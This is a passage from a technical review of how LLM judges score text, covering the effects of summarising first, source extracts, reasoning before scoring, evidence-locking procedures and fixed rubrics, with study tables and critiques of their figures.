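In this invented example, direct scoring of the 300-word answer has a variance of 0.50. Scores of any one summary have a variance of only 0.20, because a short text leaves less to interpret. However, only half of the summaries mention the oxygen, and the average scores for the two kinds of summary are 1.34 points apart. Each average is 0.67 from the overall mean, which adds 0.67², or 0.45, to the variance. Summarising first therefore has a total variance of 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65, which makes it noisier than direct scoring.

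A researcher who scores one stored summary ten times will see only the 0.20, so summarising will seem to have more than halved the noise. The other 0.45 appears only when someone writes the summary again.

Storing the summary also limits what averaging can do:

| Scores averaged | Direct scoring | New summary each time | One stored summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
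| 20 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.46 |

The figures are the variance of the final average. With one stored summary, the variance can never fall below 0.45, because every score shares that summary's errors, which act as a bias for that answer. Setting the temperature to 0 for the summary call has much the same effect, because the model then writes nearly the same summary each time. A stored summary is still useful for comparing two judges or two rubrics, because both are then tested on the same text.

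Summarising would make scores steadier in this example if the variance between summaries were below 0.30. That is plausible for a short, plain answer, which most summaries would describe similarly, but less likely for a long answer whose score depends on one wrong word.

The formula also covers a judge that summarises and scores in one response. Such a judge avoids the problem of stored summaries because it writes a new summary on each call, so repeated calls show the full variance.

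### Judging search results from summaries

The most detailed comparison of summaries with full texts comes from research on search engines. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged how relevant a document is to a search query, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Each model judged the full documents, then summaries of about 80 tokens and of about 120 tokens. GPT-4o wrote all the summaries in separate calls, without seeing the query.

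The documents came from three collections built for TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations: Deep Learning 2019 (DL-19), Deep Learning 2020 (DL-20) and Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2024 (RAG-24). Human assessors had already labelled them after reading the full documents. Agreement with those labels, by weighted kappa, was as follows:

| Judge | Text judged | DL-19 | DL-20 | RAG-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
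| GPT-4o | 80-token summary | 0.583 | 0.561 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4o | 120-token summary | 0.574 | 0.562 | 0.497 |
| GPT-4o | Full document | 0.582 | 0.560 | 0.493 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80-token summary | 0.362 | 0.245 | 0.165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 120-token summary | 0.350 | 0.313 | 0.247 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full document | 0.335 | 0.277 | 0.198 |

For GPT-4o, summaries made almost no difference. The largest gain in kappa was 0.004, and on DL-19 the 120-token summaries did slightly worse than the full documents, although Mohtadi and colleagues write that GPT-4o "consistently achieves higher scores" with summaries. Full documents had the highest Krippendorff's alpha on DL-19 (0.340, against 0.331 and 0.326 for the summaries). When the researchers reduced the labels to relevant or irrelevant, the largest gain in kappa was 0.009.

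There was also little to summarise in two of the three collections, DL-19 and DL-20, because they consist of short passages. The token counts for the whole experiment imply that an 80-token summary saved only about 11 tokens per document on DL-19 and 27 on DL-20. The judge read nearly the same amount of text either way, so similar results are to be expected. RAG-24 is a better test because its documents average 363 tokens, and the shorter summaries cut their length by about three quarters. GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.493 with or without summaries, which is a good result for summarising.

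It may not carry over to grading answers, though. Relevance depends mostly on what a document is about, and a competent summary preserves that. A single wrong word rarely changes whether a document is relevant to a query, but one like "oxygen" in the bread answer can lower a grade from 5 to 2.

GPT-4o labelled more documents irrelevant when it was given summaries instead of the full text. On RAG-24, the share rose from 21.1% with full documents to 26.1% with 80-token summaries, closer to the human assessors' 37.3%. It also moved towards the human share on the other two collections. This is probably because summaries leave out the passing mentions that made a document look slightly relevant. Losing that detail helped because GPT-4o was too lenient with full documents, but it would presumably make an already harsh judge less accurate.

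This may also explain the study's clearest gain, which was in ranking search engines. Mohtadi and colleagues used the labels to rank the engines entered in the two Deep Learning evaluations, 37 in 2019 (DL-19) and 59 in 2020 (DL-20), and compared each ranking with the one from human labels. With mean average precision, a measure of search quality that treats each document as simply relevant or not, the Kendall correlation rose from 0.886 with full documents to 0.934 with 80-token summaries on DL-19, and from 0.874 to 0.924 on DL-20. With NDCG@10, which uses the full scale and covers only the top ten results, it rose from 0.892 to 0.922 on DL-19 and barely changed on DL-20 (0.938 to 0.937).

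Llama's results are harder to interpret. On DL-20 it labelled 30.0% of documents irrelevant from the 80-token summaries and 62.7% from the 120-token ones. The Kendall correlation for mean average precision was 0.599 with the first set and 0.917 with the second. Mohtadi and colleagues attribute such swings to the model's sensitivity to compression. But the two sets of summaries had almost the same total length, so compression is an unlikely cause. Llama may have reacted to small differences in wording, or something may have gone wrong in one of the runs. Repeated runs would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the study has none. Mohtadi and colleagues use "stable" to mean that the rankings from summaries resemble the human ones.

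One result that appears to favour full documents strongly rests on a kappa that is inconsistent with the alpha reported for the same labels. With labels reduced to relevant or irrelevant, Llama's kappa on RAG-24 was 0.381 for full documents, compared with 0.181 and 0.101 for summaries, but its alpha for full documents was 0.120. With two graders and two labels, the gap between kappa and alpha depends on how often each grader uses each label, and the published shares of each label imply that an alpha of 0.120 goes with a kappa of about 0.15. The same check reproduces seven of Llama's nine pairs of figures, and the other exception is for full documents on DL-20. If the alphas are correct, full documents have no advantage over the 120-token summaries on either collection.

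The study's analysis of summary length reports only token counts and dollar costs. Judging RAG-24 with GPT-4o cost $35.10 with full documents and $22.50 with 80-token summaries, while judging DL-19 cost $9.50 and $9.00. These amounts exclude the cost of summarising, which requires a model to read each full document once, so summarising saves money only if several judges or experiments use the same summaries. Reusing the same summaries also hides the variance between summaries.

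### Grading whole novels

Judges struggle to grade some very long texts whole. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, collected 600 recent novels averaging 121,000 tokens and tested several ways of grading 150 of them. They used each book's average rating on Goodreads, a book review website, as the human score.

In the summary method, a model reads the book chapter by chapter and keeps updating a plot summary and an analysis of the characters. The judge then sees those and a few excerpts that illustrate the writing. The rival methods were to score each chapter and average the scores, or to revise a running evaluation after every chapter. For books that fitted into the models' input limit, Yang and Jin also tried giving the judge the whole book at once. The Kendall correlations between the judges' overall scores and the readers' ratings were low for every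 method:

| Judge | Whole book | Chapter average | Running evaluation | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.055 | 0.152 | 0.109 | 0.134 |
| DeepSeek-v2.5 | 0.048 | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.097 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | not tested | 0.138 | 0.099 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not tested | 0.116 | 0.067 | 0.124 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | not tested | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.083 |

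Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.134 means that the judge and the readers put two books in the same order about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the whole-book method with GPT-4o, the figure is 53%. With 150 books, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.055, so most of the gaps in any one row could be due to chance. However, the order of the methods is fairly consistent across judges. Summaries did better than the running evaluation for all six judges, and the chapter average did better than summaries for five. This is weaker evidence than six separate experiments would give, because all the judges graded the same books.

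The summaries were probably not the main obstacle, because they contained much more information about readers' ratings than the untrained judges used. Yang and Jin also trained their own small model, NovelCritique, on 176,000 reader reviews of the other 450 books. It graded from the same kind of summary and reached a correlation of 0.277, about twice GPT-4o's.

A summary should convey style less well than it conveys other qualities, and there is weak evidence of this. GPT-4o's scores for writing quality had a correlation of 0.102 with the readers' ratings when it read the chapters and 0.045 when it read the summary and excerpts. For DeepSeek, the correlations were 0.070 and 0.018. But two of the weaker judges showed the opposite pattern, and the readers gave overall ratings rather than rating the prose.

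Yang and Jin found that the commercial models' scores varied noticeably between runs even at temperature 0, so they averaged five runs. They think the length of the input caused the variation. They recommend writing one good summary and reusing it for several evaluations, partly because the results are "more stable". The scores would look more stable, but reusing one summary might only hide some of the variation. The study doesn't report how much a book's score changes when a model summarises the book again.

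Replacing GPT-4o's summaries with ones by the cheaper GPT-4o-mini caused no significant drop in agreement with readers. This suggests that the choice of summariser matters little on average. A single book's score could still depend on the summariser, since some scores could go up and others down without changing the correlation much.

### Shortening the source

A judge that grades a summary of a long report also has to read the report. In 2023 this was expensive, and models often overlooked information in the middle of a long input. *Less is More for Long Document Summary Evaluation by LLMs* (Wu, Iso and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called Extract-then-Evaluate. A program picks important sentences from the source until it reaches a set length, puts them back in their original order, and gives them to the judge (GPT-4) with the complete summary.

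The simplest way to pick sentences was to take the beginning of the document. Other versions chose the sentences that shared the most words with the summary, were closest to it in meaning, or supported or contradicted one of its statements. Unlike the other procedures, these versions only copy sentences. They pick the same ones every time, so they add no variance between runs.

Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with human scores for summaries of scientific papers, US government reports (a dataset called GovReport), biomedical papers and stories. The table gives Pearson correlations and the cost of one evaluation, for full documents and for the best extracts:

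| Texts and quality graded | Correlation, full | Correlation, best extract | Cost, full | Cost, best extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, factual consistency | 0.61 | 0.71 | $0.15 | $0.05 |
| Government reports, factual consistency | 0.33 | 0.62 | $0.10 | $0.09 |
| Scientific papers, relevance | 0.58 | 0.63 | $0.15 | $0.07 |
| Government reports, relevance | 0.12 | 0.36 | $0.10 | $0.07 |
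| Biomedical papers, faithfulness | 0.64 | 0.76 | $0.11 | $0.07 |
| Stories, faithfulness | 0.51 | 0.85 | $0.14 | $0.04 |

The best extracts matched human scores more closely than full documents did in every comparison, but these gains are overstated. Wu and colleagues tried eight lengths and six ways of picking sentences, and the "best extract" is whichever combination matched the human scores best on the same data. Choosing the highest of up to 48 correlations favours lucky ones, especially for the biomedical papers and stories, which had only 40 summaries each. The overall trend is better evidence. Correlations were generally highest for extracts of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and fell as the extracts got longer. Even with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the best extracts did better than full documents on five of the six rows, at $0.04 to $0.05 per evaluation.

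Truncation also handicapped the full-document results. Wu and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that accepted about 8,000 tokens, and they cut off the end of any source that didn't fit. The government reports average 8,553 tokens, so many of them can't have reached the judge in full. At the study's price of $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, $0.10 pays for only about 3,300 tokens, and the best extracts for factual consistency cost nearly as much. If those costs are right, the gain from 0.33 to 0.62 came from choosing the judge's text better, not from shortening it.

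Picking sentences that match the summary can also hide what the summary left out. If a summary of a report on a bridge never mentions that the bridge is unsafe, the extract may omit that fact too, and the judge then can't detect the omission. This matters little for factual consistency, which concerns only what the summary states, but it could matter a lot for relevance.

Current models accept far longer inputs, so a government report fits without Extract-then-Evaluate. Results from the GPT-4 of 2023 don't show whether a current judge would still do better with an extract.

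### Summarising and scoring in one response

There is little evidence on judges that summarise and score in a single response. Yang and Jin asked models to summarise a whole novel before grading it, and report that the models still often wrote generic critiques that missed what was particular to the book. They give no separate correlations for this prompt, so the summary's effect on the scores is unknown. A 100,000-token novel is also much harder to judge than a 300-word answer, so the result may not apply to short answers.

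A related method gave a more encouraging result. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 experiment in which a model mapped a story's events and how they caused one another, then scored the story. Correlation with human ratings rose by between 3.6% and 16.6% in relative terms, so a correlation of 0.40 would become 0.41 to 0.47. Mapping causes is more demanding than summarising because the model has to work out whether the plot makes sense, so the gain may come from that analysis rather than from condensing the story.

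The widely used judge in Petri, an open-source tool that tests AI models for bad behaviour, may do something similar with quotations. In Petri, which Anthropic first released in October 2025, one model, the auditor, plays the user in a conversation with the model under test. The judge then scores the transcript for qualities such as deception or flattery. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, lists 38 default qualities, each scored from 1 to 10. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the judge reads the complete transcript, with every message numbered. Its output includes a summary, a list of notable moments and a justification for each score above 1, all with references to specific messages.

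Petri's judge reportedly collects quotations before it scores. According to HackerNoon's *Accelerating the Frontier*, the judge first extracts highlights and citations, then bases its analysis on them. Anthropic's announcement describes Petri as scoring and summarising the target's behaviour, but doesn't give the order. Safety Research's *Scorer*, an early manual, lists the scores first and the quotations last, though the model may not write them in that order.

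The order matters because a quotation written after the score can justify it but not influence it. Unlike a summary, a quotation keeps the exact words, so a caveat or a rude tone survives as long as the judge picks the right passage. References to numbered messages also let a person check the passage quickly.

None of these descriptions of Petri compares the judge's scores with and without the highlights. The larger evaluation in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used three judges, but each judge scored each transcript only once, so it can't show how repeatable any judge's scores are.

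In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a related tool that measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. They had judges score 50 transcripts five times each and separately compared judges' scores with human labels on 40 transcripts. They didn't test whether summarising first changed the results.

Bloom does use summaries in one step. After the judge has scored every transcript in a set, a second model, the "meta-judge", receives the scores and summaries, writes a report on the whole set, and rates how varied the test scenarios were. Gupta and colleagues created six sets with different amounts of variety and found that the ratings followed the true settings closely. Summaries suit this task because they only have to convey what each scenario was about. Like the search results, this finding is weak evidence about how well summaries would work for grading an answer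 that contains one wrong word.

### What a proper test would need

A direct test would be simple to run. It needs one judge, one rubric and one set of answers with human scores, and it should change only what happens before the judge gives its score:

| Condition | What the judge reads | What comes before the score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | The full answer | Nothing |
| Summary in the same response | The full answer | A summary of about 80 tokens |
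| Equal-length reasoning | The full answer | About 80 tokens of reasoning about the score |
| Summary from a separate call | Only the summary | A summary of about 80 tokens, by another call |

The reasoning condition controls for the extra text that a summary gives the model to build on before it scores the answer. If summarising first beat direct scoring but did no better than reasoning of the same length, the benefit would come from the extra writing rather than the summary. Existing comparisons usually lack this control. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), for example, compares judges that explain their verdict before giving it with judges that give only a verdict.

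The model should write a new summary for each run, with the same temperature in every condition and caching switched off. In the separate-call condition, an extra experiment could separate the variance due to summarising from the variance due to scoring. A model would write five summaries of each answer, and the judge would score each summary four times. In the invented example, the variance of scores within a summary would be about 0.20. The variance between the five summaries' average scores would be about 0.50, which includes a quarter of the scoring variance because each average is taken over four scores. Subtracting 0.20/4 leaves the 0.45 that comes from the summaries.

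Ten runs on each of 200 answers would estimate the average variance with a standard error of about 3%, if scores are roughly normal and the answers have similar variances. The number of calls is manageable, with 8,000 to score the answers under the four conditions and 2,000 to write the separate summaries. Three runs per answer, the number used in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), would give a standard error of about 7%, still small enough to tell 0.50 from 0.65.

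Some answers should appear in both original and edited versions. One edit could introduce a single wrong fact, to test whether the judge lowers its score as much when it reads a summary as when it reads the full answer. Another could add 200 words of harmless padding, to test whether summarising reduces any reward for length. The human graders should read only the full answers, or they would miss the same details as the judge.

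Studies need to report repeatability separately from agreement with human scores. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, for example, reports the standard deviation of repeated scores and the share of exact repeats separately from its comparison with people. Studies also need to compare the variance between runs with the variance between answers. Suppose direct scoring has a variance of 0.50 between runs and 1.00 between answers, so that two thirds of the total variance reflects the answers. If summaries make all the answers look more alike, the variances might fall to 0.20 between runs and 0.30 between answers, and the share reflecting the answers would drop to 60%. The scores would vary less from run to run, but the judge would be slightly worse at telling the answers apart.

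## Explanations, evidence and checklists before the score

Text that a judge writes before its score can make the score more accurate, but it doesn't always. Reasoning helps most when there is something definite to check, such as a proof or a program. Quoting evidence first makes little difference while the judge can see the answers, and removing the answers makes its verdicts worse. Writing the criteria once and reusing them makes verdicts more consistent, though the main test didn't measure whether they also became more accurate.

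### Why the order matters

Each token depends only on the text before it, so if a judge reads prompt x and writes a score s followed by an explanation e, the probability of the whole output is

P(s, e | x) = P(s | x) × P(e | x, s)

The score depends on the prompt alone, so the explanation cannot have caused it. With the explanation first, the formula becomes

P(e, s | x) = P(e | x) × P(s | x, e)

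and the score can now change with the explanation. Take the bread answer "Fermentation produces oxygen, which the gluten traps until baking sets the crumb." A judge that scores first might give it a 4 and notice the wrong gas only while explaining. A judge that explains first can notice the oxygen in time to give a 2.

The request for an explanation is part of the prompt, so it can affect the score even when the explanation comes last. An explanation that comes first may not determine the score, because the model may lean towards a score from the start and write reasons that fit it.

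Many current models write long reasoning before the reply that the user sees, so a score at the top of the reply may still depend on reasoning. Singh (2026) points out in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* that the order of the visible text therefore doesn't show when such a model reached its verdict.

Early tests of explanations were discouraging. In the survey by Gu and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo performed worse as a judge when asked for an explanation, though that model is now outdated. JUDGE-BENCH, Bavaresco and colleagues' larger comparison of models with human graders, found that chain of thought (reasoning a model writes out before its final answer) did not reliably improve agreement with people.

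### The most likely score and the average score

One explanation for these results lies in the probabilities that a judge assigns to the possible scores. Software that takes the likeliest score uses the mode of this distribution, while G-Eval's weighted average is the mean. Three invented answers show how much the two can differ:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
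| F | 0% | 0% | 5% | 50% | 45% | 4 | 4.40 |
| G | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 0% | 4 | 3.40 |
| H | 10% | 15% | 20% | 15% | 40% | 5 | 3.60 |

F and G tie by the mode, although F came close to a 5 and the judge put substantial probability on lower scores for G. The mode also ranks H first, even though the judge gave it a 45% chance of a 3 or less. The mean ranks F first by a wide margin. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes the general problem that the mode gives many different distributions the same score, which discards information about the judge's uncertainty.

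*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods with four judges: GPT-4o and three much smaller models. The main test set was RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of answers, each with the better one labelled. In the pointwise version, the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, and the answer with the higher score won. A tie counted as half right. Across all the models, formats and subsets, the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases.

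Ties account for nearly all of the difference in accuracy between the mean and the mode in pointwise scoring. When GPT-4o scored without reasoning, the mode tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the better answer in 72% of those. Since a tie counts as half correct, using the mean on these pairs adds 3.7 points, out of a total gap of 4.0 (84.0% for the mode against 88.0% for the mean). For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points.

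The mean should therefore help less when the final score has to be a whole number. Rounding it reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.0% to 85.2%, only slightly above the mode. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, also got mixed results with rounded means. They tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text. They counted how often each method matched the human score exactly on seven collections of essays, dialogues and other texts. With Jev, the rounded mean did significantly better than the mode on four collections and never significantly worse. With the Decider, it did better on two and worse on two. The comparison isn't exact because only the mode version let the model answer "cannot assess".

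### Reasoning can make a judge look surer than it is

Wang and colleagues also ran every judge with and without a brief explanation before the score. For pointwise scoring on RewardBench, the accuracies were:

| Judge | Mode, with reasoning | Mode, without | Mean, with reasoning | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
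| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Removing the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 with the mode. Most of this gain came from the small models. For GPT-4o, the strongest judge, removing the reasoning raised accuracy by 0.6 points with the mean and lowered it by 1.1 with the mode, so the averages are a poor guide to the effect on a strong model.

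Reasoning also narrowed the distribution of scores. On the 9-point scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution averaged about 0.3 points with reasoning and 0.8 without. Once the judge has written "the answer leaves out the oven", it puts nearly all its probability on the score that fits this sentence. The mean then adds little information to the mode, which explains why removing the reasoning helped the mean much more than the mode.

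A judge can have a narrow score distribution after reasoning and still give a different score on the next run. Suppose it grades the answer "Yeast gives off gas and the dough holds the bubbles". In half of its runs, its reasoning focuses on the missing oven, and it then gives a 3 with 95% probability and a 4 with 5%. In the other half, its reasoning focuses on what the answer gets right, and those probabilities are reversed. After any one piece of reasoning, the standard deviation is only 0.22, so the judge looks almost certain. But over many runs it gives each score half the time, so two runs match only 50% of the time. A judge that scored directly, with a 50% probability of each score, would be just as repeatable, and its distribution would show the uncertainty.

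The variance in scores divides the same way when the judge reasons before scoring as when it summarises first. Wang and colleagues had the judge choose the most likely token at each step of its reasoning, so each score is based on a single piece of reasoning. Their standard deviations therefore leave out the variation between different pieces of reasoning.

Reasoning was more useful to the small models when they chose directly between two answers. Without it, Llama's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6% with the mean, and Prometheus's from 69.7% to 48.8%, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4o again did slightly better without reasoning (90.5% against 88.6%). Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts at once is harder for a small model, so it gains more from reasoning than it loses in information.

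### Models trained to reason

Those judges were ordinary models that wrote a short explanation on request. Newer models are trained to reason at length, mostly on problems with checkable answers, and the results for them are better.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, used small Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so the same model served in both conditions. They showed each RewardBench pair in both orders. For the 4B model, the largest they tested, accuracy changed as follows:

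| Category | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Chat Hard (subtle differences) | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning (mainly maths and code) | 77.1% | 96.1% |

Reasoning brought an average gain of 10.5 points and took about 1.8 times the computation. With reasoning, the verdict also stayed the same 91% of the time when the order of the answers was swapped, compared with 83% without it. On ordinary chat, reasoning added only one point, partly because the judge was already right on 95% of pairs.

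Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar pattern with Qwen3 models of up to 8B on three test sets. Reasoning improved judgments most in maths and coding, while judgments about safety and knowledge improved little and sometimes got worse. In the individual cases they read, reasoning helped when the judge had to verify intermediate steps and hurt when it led the judge to bring in irrelevant considerations. This plausibly explains both results, but it is based on selected examples.

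Results from maths and coding are a poor guide to grading summaries and essays, which have no step that is simply right or wrong. On such texts, the evidence is less favourable to reasoning before scoring. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (2025) tested judges on translations and on SummEval, a collection of news summaries. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generally did worse than its non-reasoning counterpart, except on the factual consistency of summaries. This exception is consistent with the maths and coding results, because checking a summary's claims against its source is also a kind of verification. However, OpenAI's o3-mini judged translations better when it reasoned more.

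Two studies from autumn 2026 cover more recent models. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) had judges assess whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. Judges generally did better at higher reasoning settings, and GPT-5.6 Sol at the maximum setting identified which subgoal an agent was pursuing almost as well as people did (97.0% against 98.4%). But some models did better with no reasoning than with a little, and more reasoning tended to make judges count too many subgoals as feasible.

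Rao and Callison-Burch compared two decision models, Jev and the Decider, which write no text at all, with three language models that reason before answering (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Nine collections of human-graded texts gave 27 comparisons for each decision model. Jev was significantly more accurate in four and less accurate in four, while the Decider was more accurate in eight and less accurate in five. Setting the language models to high reasoning effort didn't change the overall conclusion. A judge can evidently be competitive without writing anything, but the decision models are different models with different training, so an ordinary language model with its reasoning switched off might do worse.

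### Locking the evidence before the verdict

Some procedures control what the judge writes more tightly than free reasoning does. Proof-Before-Preference, from Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, is meant to stop a judge from picking a winner on irrelevant grounds and inventing reasons afterwards. It compares two summaries of a document in three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Each note must quote or point to the passage that supports it, and the judge may not name a winner.
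2. The notes are now fixed. Using only these notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. The judge adds up the scores, with equal weights unless told otherwise, and the higher total wins.

Tapwal and colleagues tested this with five small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model compared 1,000 pairs of summaries at temperature 0. In most tests, the same language model had paraphrased both summaries, so they were similar in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The researchers then labelled one summary in each pair as written by a language model and the other as written by a traditional program. Since the texts stayed the same, any change in the verdicts had to come from the labels.

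The results for Gemma 2 9B are typical. "Criteria named" is a prompt that lists the four criteria but doesn't fix any notes.

| Procedure | Picks summary 1, no labels | Tie, no labels | Picks summary 1, labelled "LLM" | Tie, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 54.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Criteria named | 9.7% | 84.0% | 68.0% | 21.5% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 3.4% | 93.7% | 3.9% | 92.5% |

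The labels had a large effect on the first two procedures and almost none on the third. Padding one summary with redundant text gave a similar result. It moved at most 2% of verdicts towards the padded summary under Proof-Before-Preference, compared with 4% to 11% for direct verdicts and 9% to 14% when the prompt named the criteria. Naming the criteria without fixing the notes therefore made the judges more vulnerable to padding.

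These effects are large, but a judge that always answered "tie" would do better on all of these tests. With Proof-Before-Preference, the five models produced ties on 82% to 94% of unlabelled pairs. That is close to the human figure, so most of these ties are probably right. It is still unclear whether the procedure can find the better summary when there is one. Tapwal and colleagues report that judges overwhelmingly preferred language models' summaries to those of traditional programs, but these results contain no ties and aren't broken down by procedure.

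The comparison with direct verdicts may also be unfair. The published prompt for direct verdicts allows a tie, yet none of the five models returned one in 1,000 comparisons, and the paper states elsewhere that this procedure "cannot abstain". If the judges had to choose between two nearly identical texts, it is unsurprising that a label determined their choice. Both of the simpler prompts also ask for the verdict before the explanation, although the paper describes the second as reasoning first. The study reports no confidence intervals. It measures resistance to misleading labels but does not measure repeatability, because it doesn't repeat any comparison.

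Singh filled this gap by testing judges on 1,500 pairs of answers for which people had a clear preference, drawn from three collections of human preferences. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both with reasoning switched on, and each followed four procedures. In the standard procedure, the judge compared the answers, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. In the structured procedure, it first listed criteria and exact evidence, still in a single call. In the third, "evidence lock", one call wrote the evidence and a second chose a winner from that evidence without seeing the question or the answers. The fourth, which was stricter, assessed each answer in a separate call and compared the assessments in a third.

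| Procedure | Agreement with people, Claude | Agreement, GPT-5 | Verdict changes after swap, Claude | Changes after swap, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.3% | 75.8% | 11% | 8% |
| Structured, one call | 76.0% | 75.6% | 9% | 8% |
| Evidence lock, two calls | 71.7% | 70.0% | 19% | 16% |
| Separate assessments, three calls | 67.3% | 69.2% | 19% | 13% |

Listing evidence first made no significant difference for either judge. Deciding from the evidence alone lowered agreement with people by 4.3 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5, compared with the structured procedure. It was also less accurate than the standard procedure on all three collections. Claude wrote more than three times as much text per judgment as under the standard procedure (4,183 tokens against 1,279).

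The most likely cause is that the notes leave something out and the second call can't go back and check, which is also why scoring from a summary is risky. However, Singh's procedure changes several things at once, including the number of calls, so the experiment can't confirm this. Some of the extra changes after a swap may also be random, because both judges sampled their output and a procedure with two calls has two chances to vary. Repeating some pairs in the same order would have shown how much of the change was due to the order.

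Singh's result and Tapwal and colleagues' result are compatible. Singh's judges could also declare a tie, but the human labels always had a winner, so a tie could never count as agreement. If working from notes makes judges more likely to rate two answers as equal, that would help on near-identical summaries and hurt on pairs with a real difference. Neither study tests this directly, and they used very different models. Singh recommends keeping the notes as a record that people can check, and letting the judge see both the notes and the original answers when it decides.

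### One rubric for every comparison

A judge can write down its criteria before comparing answers, instead of writing notes on the answers. In *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models still favour answers with superficial polish, and that having the judge write an evaluation plan first significantly reduced this bias.

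A judge that writes a new plan for each comparison could still change its criteria from one pair to the next. It might value brevity when one answer is long and detail when another is short. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* calls this "situational preference" and tests a remedy with SAGE, its collection of 650 questions with six answers each. The judge writes one rubric per question and uses it to compare all 15 pairs of answers, each in both orders.

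SAGE needs no human labels because it only checks whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with each other. Its first measure is the share of pairs on which the judge contradicts itself when the answers swap places. The second is the smallest number of a question's 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking. For example, no ranking fits if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. On the harder half of SAGE, where one model wrote all six answers, the fixed rubric lowered the first measure by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so a judge that contradicted itself on 40% of pairs would do so on about 34% with the rubric.

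The first measure largely determines the second, because every pair with contradictory verdicts needs at least one change. Without the rubric, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave contradictory verdicts on 25% of the hard pairs, or 3.75 of the 15, and needed 4.08 changes per question. Circular preferences therefore added very little, and both measures mostly show how often swapping the answers changes the verdict.

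The experiment also compares a fixed rubric with no rubric, so the benefit might come from thinking about criteria first rather than from reusing the same rubric. Testing this would require a third condition in which the judge writes a new rubric for each pair.

Other SAGE tests suggest that writing before the verdict does improve consistency, at least for weaker judges. Most judges became less consistent on the easier questions when the researchers told them to give only a verdict. On the harder questions, Qwen3 30B became 52% less consistent, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high also helped, but less than the fixed rubric did.

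Across 13 models, those with better SAGE scores also made fewer errors on labelled questions (a Spearman correlation of 0.88 for the second measure). But this compares different models, so it doesn't show that a prompt which makes one model more consistent also makes it more accurate.

The best evidence here on accuracy comes from Jayarao and colleagues, who gave their judges a ready-made rubric for each part of RewardBench. On safety questions, the rubric raised the 4B model's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while reasoning raised it to 87.7%. The rubric also raised the 1.7B model's accuracy from 71.6% to 84.5%, while reasoning barely helped. The smallest model, at 0.6B, fell from 47.8% to 44.0% with the rubric, contrary to the paper's statement that rubrics did better at every size. On ordinary chat, the rubric lowered the 4B model's accuracy by two points.

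Rubrics suit safety questions because the right verdict depends on a policy, such as when a model should refuse a request, and a judge can't work out someone else's policy by reasoning. The researchers also wrote these rubrics for specific parts of the benchmark, so the rubrics may have given the judge the criteria behind the labels. A judge that writes its own rubric doesn't have that advantage.

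## Rating scales, rubric wording and reference answers

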